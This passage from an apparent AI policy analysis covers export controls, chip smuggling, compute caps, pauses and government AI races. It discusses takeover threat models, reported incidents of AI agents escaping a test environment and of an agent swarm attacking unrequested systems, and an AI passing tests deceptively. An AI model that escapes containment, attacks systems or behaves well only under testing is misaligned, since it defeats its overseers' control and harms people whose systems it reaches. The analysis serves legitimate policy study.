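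Public tests may understate how far behind open models are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Defenders could use those months, but the lead is too short for plans that depend on a lasting monopoly.

### Export controls in practice

Export controls have limited China's supply of chips more clearly than the capability of its AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. It projects that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the leading open-weight model in its cyber comparison comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company with far less access to chips than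 its American competitors.

A sevenfold difference in computing power has thus produced a lag of months in what the best models can do. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which could matter more in a military rivalry. American controls explain only part of China's shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also attributes it to the unreliable, badly documented software for Chinese chips.

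Smuggling has partly offset the shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese AI compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch made this estimate in two ways. The first started with chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each probably sold, giving a median of 700,000. The results roughly agree, but the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which Epoch based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

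Trade records also suggest this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than an advanced training run needs.

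The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The department also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but the government never enforced.

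On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under questioning by the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

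McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them. In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies not to supply, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire also points to a remaining gap in the rules, which allow sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. A registry that tracked chips after their first sale would help in cases like Megaspeed's, but someone would still have to check who really owned the registered companies.

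McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Effects on each pathway

| Pathway | Reporting threshold | Export controls | Registry and location checks | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Warns officials of large runs without stopping them | Slow foreign developers but not the leaders | Help to enforce a cap | Delays it while the dangerous system needs a large run |
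| Armed AI rivalry | Informs a government mainly about its own companies | Slow the rival but can sharpen the rivalry | Expose smuggling and could help verify a treaty | Helps the hostile side unless it is bound too |
| Gradual disempowerment | Almost no effect | Almost no effect where AI remains available | Almost no effect | Slows better AI but leaves existing AI in use |
| Misuse | Misses small or specialised models | Delay some attackers | Little effect on people using downloaded models | Delays new abilities until smaller runs can produce them |
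| Seizure of power | Shows officials who is training large models | Favour companies and officials in the leading country | Show who holds chips, but could help a government take them | Gives power to whoever grants exemptions |
| Great-power war | Little effect | Can raise tensions | Could reassure both sides if both take part | Could reassure both sides if both obey |

To help against a fast takeover, a cap has to work before the takeover begins. In the LessWrong thread's calculation, an unrestricted bloc with a tenth of the world's resources needed about three and a third extra doublings, which would take a little over three weeks at one doubling a week. China now has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and at that rate the same number of doublings would take about two and a half years. A cap could therefore delay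 preparations for a takeover by years, even if it would barely slow an AI that was already doubling its resources every week. A cap on training also would not stop an AI from improving its algorithms on chips it already had.

Export controls work best when the threat is a hostile state gaining a military lead, but they can also intensify the competition. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, says, "Losing this race is not an option." People who think this way restrict China's access to chips so that the United States can get ahead, and they have no reason to want American development to slow. The controls also give China more reason to build an industry that American rules cannot reach.

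Nick Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, gives a further reason to doubt export controls. Weakening China's position might bring a reluctant China to negotiate limits on AI, but if China already wanted an agreement, a larger lead might make the United States less willing to accept one. Marsh therefore leaves export controls out of the recommendations and says that opinion on them varies within the AI Futures Project.

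None of the four measures does much about gradual disempowerment. An employer that replaces its staff with an existing AI model needs no new training run, and most such employers are in countries that can buy all the chips they want. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even if training had stopped, companies could have kept handing more work to AI.

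Restrictions on chips can also concentrate power. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The November rule exempts American companies, which gives them a further advantage in the five newly restricted countries. A cap could also concentrate power if officials exempted military projects or a few trusted developers.

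### Compute overhang

A common objection to caps is that they could create a *compute overhang*, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in ability when the limits end. Suppose a government capped training runs for two years while companies went on buying chips to run existing models. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold each year, developers would have 6.25 times as much when the cap ended. If methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could get 9 times as much from each calculation. The next training run could then be equivalent to one about 56 times as large as the cap allowed.

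Without the cap, developers would have reached the same point in smaller steps. The overhang therefore removes the systems in between, which researchers could have studied for early signs of trouble, but doesn't make the final system more powerful. The cap also gives people two more years to prepare. That delay is worth the loss of the intermediate systems if researchers can learn most of what they need to know about safety from the models they already have, but not if they learn it mainly by working with new ones.

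Nobody has capped training and then lifted the cap, so the evidence about the effects of doing so is indirect. The large improvement in OpenAI's o1 came from a new method rather than a much larger training run. Methods like this could accumulate while a cap was in force.

Export controls are a closer comparison for chips. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock when the American government opened the way to selling them to China, while Huawei could make the equivalent of only about 390,000 in 2026. Selling them could close a gap of almost two years, the time Huawei would need to produce a similar chip. So a restriction can leave a stock of chips that reaches the restricted side quickly once sales are allowed. But that would help one country catch up, rather than let the whole industry leap past the best existing models.

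The overhang may also be smaller than the calculation gives. Companies buy chips to make money, and they would buy fewer if they could not train better models. Much of the progress in methods may come from better data, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and some of that data comes from better models. A cap that held back those models would also slow this progress.

How a government ends a cap also matters. Raising the limit fourfold every six months would spread the 56-fold jump over about a year and a half and let researchers examine several systems along the way. A gradual increase is no longer possible if the cap collapses because one country breaks an agreement, which is a good reason to restrict chip production as well as chip use. Halting development altogether raises the same problem on a larger scale.

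### Cheap and costly versions

Reporting and registries can be cheap if they cover only the chips in large data centres and not personal computers, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. But a registry could reveal business secrets, give a rival a list of sites to sabotage, or make it easier for a government to take over private computing power.

Marsh proposes that the United States start alone, using intelligence agencies to find data centres abroad and existing legal powers to collect information at home. It could later compare its records with a Chinese registry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials need this information even to enforce the controls they already have.

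The break-even formula shows how much this difference in lost value matters. As before, suppose that a fast takeover has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the threat model is real. A registry that reduced the future's value by 0.001 per cent and lowered that chance by only 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile at a credence in the threat model of about 1 per cent. A cap that reduced the future's value by 1 per cent and lowered the chance by 5 points would need a credence of about 19 per cent. If the cap also added one percentage point of risk from armed AI rivalry, it would need about 38 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a cap that omits a hostile state can easily add that much risk.

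Marsh also proposes preparing to convert data centres to *inference-only* use, in which they can run approved models but cannot train new ones. Companies would fight an order to switch off their chips, because they would lose most of their income. They might accept a limit on training more readily if they could keep serving customers. The government would pay for research, test the equipment in small data centres and train a few thousand installers and auditors, who would be ready if the United States and China reached an agreement.

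Preparing for conversion has few drawbacks, but carrying it out would impose a hard cap, with all the drawbacks of one. Models might also keep improving despite the cap. Reasoning models such as o1 learn partly from answers that models generate, so a data centre that only ran models could still produce training data for a hidden one elsewhere. And if longer thinking makes a model better, people could get more out of an approved model without training it.

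Marsh wants work on both proposals to start soon because each year there are more chips to find and China makes more of its own. Chips that Chinese factories supply to Chinese buyers don't appear in American sellers' records, so officials who start counting late will have to look for them from outside China.

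## Pausing AI development

A pause is a decision to stop or slow AI development, ranging from one company holding back a model for a month to a worldwide ban with no end date. Limits on chips slow development indirectly, by making models harder to train, but governments would probably need control over chips to enforce a long pause.

### Four kinds of pause

In a *unilateral pause*, one company or country stops while the others carry on. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Nobody has to set up a regulator or sign a treaty, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It would be short, because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

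In a *coordinated slowdown*, several companies or countries agree to increase AI capabilities more slowly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

A *conditional pause* begins when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model failing a safety test, and ends when developers have fixed the problem. A regulator could impose one by allowing AGI only if it met certain standards. Bostrom thinks this might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that precise standards would be hard to write. To prevent a fast takeover, the trigger would also have to occur before the AI could resist being stopped.

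An *indefinite ban* has no end date, though its supporters may expect to lift it one day. It stops development until somebody shows that it is safe, whereas a conditional pause lets development continue until somebody finds a danger.

### The case for a halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues for a very long stop in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team expects AI that could cause a catastrophe within years or decades. It says that researchers do not yet know, even in principle, how to inspect the goals of today's most advanced systems properly, and that learning to shape such goals may take decades. It compares four ways the world might respond:

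- **Light touch:** companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
- **US national project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over everyone else's AI.
- **Threat of sabotage:** great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them.
- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them.

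The team rates each scenario on four risks. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

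The team concludes that every scenario except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The halt would cover the training and use of dangerous AI and could last for decades. But the team admits that a halt lacks enough political support, so it mainly asks for the off switch. People who doubt that AI will escape control could still want a way to stop a terrorist's AI project.

These ratings are judgements, and they assume that the halt works while allowing for the chance that the national project fails. The team describes the national project as depending on several uncertain conditions, such as keeping a large lead, and its ratings reflect that uncertainty. It describes the halt as something countries have agreed on and can enforce. It lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the low ratings don't account for the chance that the halt collapses.

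A government deciding whether to attempt a halt has to consider what happens if it fails as well as if it holds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without a halt and 5 per cent with one that holds, but 30 per cent if countries agree to a halt and then cheat. Attempting a halt then lowers the risk only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of holding. The off switch is easier to justify because countries can build and test much of it before they rely on it.

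Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarises it, they want a treaty under which nations enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

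If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a country gains nothing by building it before its enemies. The usual objection to a pause, that a rival might win the race, is then only a reason to make the pause global. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can't dismiss the objection so easily, because by that estimate a rival that wins the race has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with a working superintelligence.

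### Bostrom's case for building it fairly soon

Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, mostly from age and disease. About 170,000 people die each day. Superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have an average of about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

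(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added just 20 years, launching would increase life expectancy only at risks below 33 per cent, or below 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good.

Nobody is limited to these two choices, however, and Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe from launching today, and s the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is:

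E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is where waiting slightly longer would make no difference:

t∗ = (1/s) ln(p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁))

If this is negative, it is best to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). That threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk.

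| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at rates in between. Launching early makes sense when progress is fast because the risk is soon low enough, and when it is slow because waiting barely helps. For example, if the risk falls by 2 per cent a year, a year's delay takes it from 50 to 49 per cent, while about 2.5 per cent of people die in that year under the model's assumptions.

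Bostrom then changes some assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they give less weight to the extra centuries. A discount rate of 3 per cent lengthens the table's 8-month wait to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be much better, impatient people would want the launch sooner. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens the wait, though not dramatically.

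Someone could accept Bostrom's formula and still support a long halt. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, which is closer to how MIRI sees the problem, the best wait is about 21 years. However, MIRI would be unlikely to agree to launch then, because the risk would be 32 per cent.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A constant 2.5 per cent a year gives an average of 40 more years of life, but people mostly die when they are old, and the world's population is fairly young. Of some 8 billion people, 170,000 die each day, or only about 0.8 per cent a year. That rate lowers the 19 per cent threshold in the table to about 6 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

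This correction also lowers the break-even credence. For someone who counts only living people and expects 1,400-year lives, a two-year pause reduces the future's value by about 1.4 per cent at the real death rate. If the pause halved a 20 per cent risk of a fast takeover, it would break even at a credence of about 14 per cent in that threat model, compared with about 45 per cent at Bostrom's death rate.

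### A short pause before launch

Safety research may progress faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems before then. Once they have AGI, they can examine it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. He expects progress to return to its earlier, moderate rate for several years and then become very slow.

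Under these assumptions, it is often best to pause for a few months or years after AGI is ready but before people use it widely. It can even be best to hurry until AGI is ready and then pause, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

Amodei makes a similar point about earlier calls for a pause, arguing that models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from extra time. Amodei now considers models capable enough to study and thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

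In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, said that a late pause would also let companies use safer training methods, even if those methods were 2 to 10 times slower. A company in a race could not easily accept that delay. But Irving also wants governments to slow development now. All the evidence so far comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he fears that methods that work on them may fail on superintelligence.

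A pause that begins when AGI is ready is dangerous if the main threat is a fast takeover. Bostrom assumes in his model that developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it, and that the danger comes when they launch it. But a system capable of a fast takeover might escape during the study, or improve itself before anyone decided whether to launch it. Stopping earlier would be safer, even if researchers then learned less each month.

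The advice to hurry first also assumes that someone will be able to stop later. In the model, one decision-maker controls both the speed of development and the pause. In reality, companies racing to build AGI might reach it at about the same time, and none could then pause without falling behind.

Bostrom's most flexible model replaces a fixed date with a rule that depends on the results of safety tests. The model assumes that the new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time.

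The average risk starts at 50 per cent. One passed test would then lower the estimate to about 20 per cent, and one failed test would raise it to about 80 per cent. The best policy is therefore to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Tests let people avoid both a long wait for a safe system and a hasty launch of a dangerous one, if they are willing to act on the results.

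A misaligned AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If such systems passed as often as safe ones, researchers couldn't tell from a pass whether an AI was misaligned. For a threat model that involves deception, a conditional pause needs a trigger that the AI can't easily avoid, such as a rule that development stays paused until researchers can check the AI's goals directly.

### Whose lives count

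All of Bostrom's models count only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this, leaves future generations for later work, and adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this disclaimer lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while policymakers act on it. Häggström is especially alarmed that some versions of the models recommend launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk. This happens when safety research achieves almost nothing, because waiting would then only let more people die before the launch.

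Häggström also argues that the models ignore most of what living people want, because many people care about future generations and few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but not their concern for people not yet born. He thinks the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting roughly balances the wish to save grandparents by hurrying.

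Häggström also demands that a solid majority of the world's population consent to the launch, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. A pause also affects people who haven't agreed to it, above all those who are dying. But there is good reason to demand more agreement for the launch than for a pause, because a later majority could end a pause and nobody could reverse an extinction.

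Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Some critics have pointed out that, in the two-choice model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, but anyone who cares about humanity's future should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

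The models also leave out some bad outcomes in which people survive. Someone who used obedient AI to seize power could decide who received the new medicine and keep that power for centuries. Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if other research were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent.

The best date to launch superintelligence changes a great deal if the aim is to keep humanity alive. According to Bostrom, a 2021 model by Damon Binder weighs the one-time risk of the launch against the risks that build up while people wait, such as nuclear war. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. Waiting another year makes survival more likely only if safety is improving faster than that, because otherwise the wait adds more risk from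 other dangers than it removes from the launch.

In the same terms as before, let h be the yearly background risk of an existential catastrophe. Humanity survives both the wait and the launch with probability e^(−ht)(1 − p₀e^(−st)), which is highest when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + s). This is almost Bostrom's rule, with humanity's risk of dying in place of an individual's.

If the background risk, h, is 0.1 per cent a year and safety research cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, the launch should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 per cent. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, this takes about 29 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives eight months. But if a tense, badly enforced pause raised the background risk to 1 per cent a year, the best wait would drop to about eight years.

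### What a pause does to each pathway

A pause gives researchers time to reduce the risk of a fast takeover, so its value depends on how much progress they make during it. Suppose the leading company has a 20 per cent risk of losing control, and safety research halves this risk each year. If the company uses up a three-month lead by pausing, the risk falls to about 17 per cent. After that, a less careful company may take the lead, so most of the benefit requires a pause that also covers its competitors. The pause would also have to cover the work that AI systems do on improving AI, which a cap on training would not restrict.

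Irving thinks fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and political leaders, could agree to slow development substantially. They might find it easier to start a slowdown than to maintain one, because company chiefs can be replaced and a new government can withdraw from a treaty.

A pause is most dangerous when the threat is armed AI rivalry. If a country leads a hostile rival by eight months and stops for a year, the rival could finish four months ahead. A rival that had been catching up by copying the leader's models might slow down too, but it would still gain ground. Bostrom warns that work could move to the least cooperative states, but also describes a smaller agreement that would avoid much of this problem. If American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were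 idle.

Even an agreement between equals could lead to war if one side accused the other of cheating. A pause can calm a crisis between great powers only if each side can verify that the other is complying before fear makes an attack seem attractive.

Exemptions from a pause could make it easier to seize power. Bostrom expects that if a government stopped companies from developing AI but let the military continue, there would be less transparency and democratic oversight, and a higher risk of a coup. A ban without exemptions would avoid this, but the authority that enforced it worldwide could itself become oppressive.

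Stopping the leading developers would delay new AI abilities that people could misuse. Existing open-weight models would remain available, and developers who were behind could keep catching up unless the pause covered them too. Defenders would gain time to fix software and prepare for pandemics, though without the help of better AI.

Gradual disempowerment would continue during most kinds of pause, as it would under a cap on training. Irving is fairly unconcerned about the economic cost of stopping new training because companies have barely begun to use the models they have. If progress stopped for ten years, Irving says, people would keep learning to get more out of those models. But this means employers could also keep replacing workers throughout the pause.

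Ben, who fears this pathway, should therefore support a pause only if institutions would use the time. Legislatures could pass the rules he wants on human decision-making and on life without wages. They could also do so without a pause, but AI would be advancing as they debated. If they did nothing, people would depend more on AI at the end of the pause than at the start.

Some of Bostrom's warnings apply to every pathway. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to stop again when it mattered. Badly written rules could fill researchers' time with paperwork without making AI safer. A halt meant to last two years could become permanent, and one that covered only training could create a compute overhang. These risks are good reasons to state in advance what a pause must achieve and how it will end.

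### The dispute of 2026

Amodei published the proposal for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

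The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. On 18 September, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement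 in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged strong pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work. If the plaintiffs won, companies could still pause unilaterally, but competition makes such pauses the hardest to sustain, and companies would have trouble agreeing on longer ones. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation either, but President Trump rejected the calls for it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

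Companies can also pause on their own after an accident. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. A unilateral pause triggered by an escape could come too late to stop a fast takeover.

Congress could make all American developers slow down together without an agreement between them. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

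*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills that would also let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would help against misuse by the public, but an AI could escape while its developer was using it only internally.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. This power is better suited to preventing a fast takeover than the emergency authority is, since officials could use it before any danger was immediate. It might also help with gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an emergency, if officials used it to keep AI progress at a pace institutions could adapt to. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three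 years, though possibly in 10 to 20, and the swarm that Amodei fears could arrive before the law took effect.

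## Government-funded races to build advanced AI

A pause is most dangerous when a hostile state could use it to get ahead. People who fear this above all may instead want their own government to pay to build advanced AI before its rivals do. If AI can produce weapons that nobody can resist, a country without it cannot defend itself against a country that has it, so the best defence is to build it first. This is the reasoning behind the crash programme that the LessWrong thread matched to armed AI rivalry.

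### Proposals and programmes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-funded race to build advanced AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote this claim in *The Manhattan Trap* and use it to argue against the proposal. Aschenbrenner also wanted to limit the risks of racing. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the plan was for the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on alignment while AI was improving fastest, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

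In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4 per cent of American output, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share of one year's output today would be about $124 billion. The paper describes a hypothetical AI version as a desert compound where leading researchers work with chips that the government has ordered companies to supply.

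The American government has announced nothing on that scale, but it has funded the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a first supercomputer, and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partner organisations, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but its examples are systems that simulate electricity grids or speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants.

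Public funding for the mission is less certain. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, although it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter, reports more than $250 million from the Department of Energy for research awards and a planned $1.3 billion from the Department of Defense in fiscal year 2027. But Congress may not agree to the spending. The president asked to move $1.2 billion to an Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, and the House spending bill gave that office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

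The Trump administration presents Genesis as part of its competition with China (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*), but Genesis is not a race to superintelligence. Its whole $5 billion would cover about half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three months of 2026. Private companies already compete to build the most capable AI, so a government-funded race would matter only if it added money, secrecy or state control.

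### The premises of the race argument

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the race. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should fear a race.

The advantage would be decisive only if military power jumped suddenly. If it grew gradually, other countries would notice and could catch up or interfere. The new system would also have to prevent a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating, perhaps by finding its submarines. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. If Fearon is right, a country may still need to match its rivals' drones and cyberweapons, but it doesn't need to reach superintelligence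 first. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence, and object only to the race.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the race story. This evidence concerns what China does in public, and a secret programme could look much the same from outside. But if China has no such programme, an American crash programme meant to beat China might provoke it to start one.

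The United States would also have to finish before anyone stopped it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to do this without a serious risk of war:

- **Rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because other countries can monitor construction, electricity use and researchers' movements. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
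- **Rivals think they might win.** They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody had a lead to spend on safety.

Theft creates a similar problem. A rival that can steal the model has less reason to bomb the data centre, but the theft eliminates the developer's lead.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on using that lead to make the system safe. Katzke and Futerman reply that the sudden jump in ability needed to make the system decisive also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be a disaster for the country that built it. This is their strongest argument, because the case for a race is strongest in much the same futures where Anna has most reason to fear a fast takeover. It doesn't settle the matter, though, since the same system would be just as dangerous if a rival lost control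 of it.

A government might also choose not to use its lead to work on safety. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

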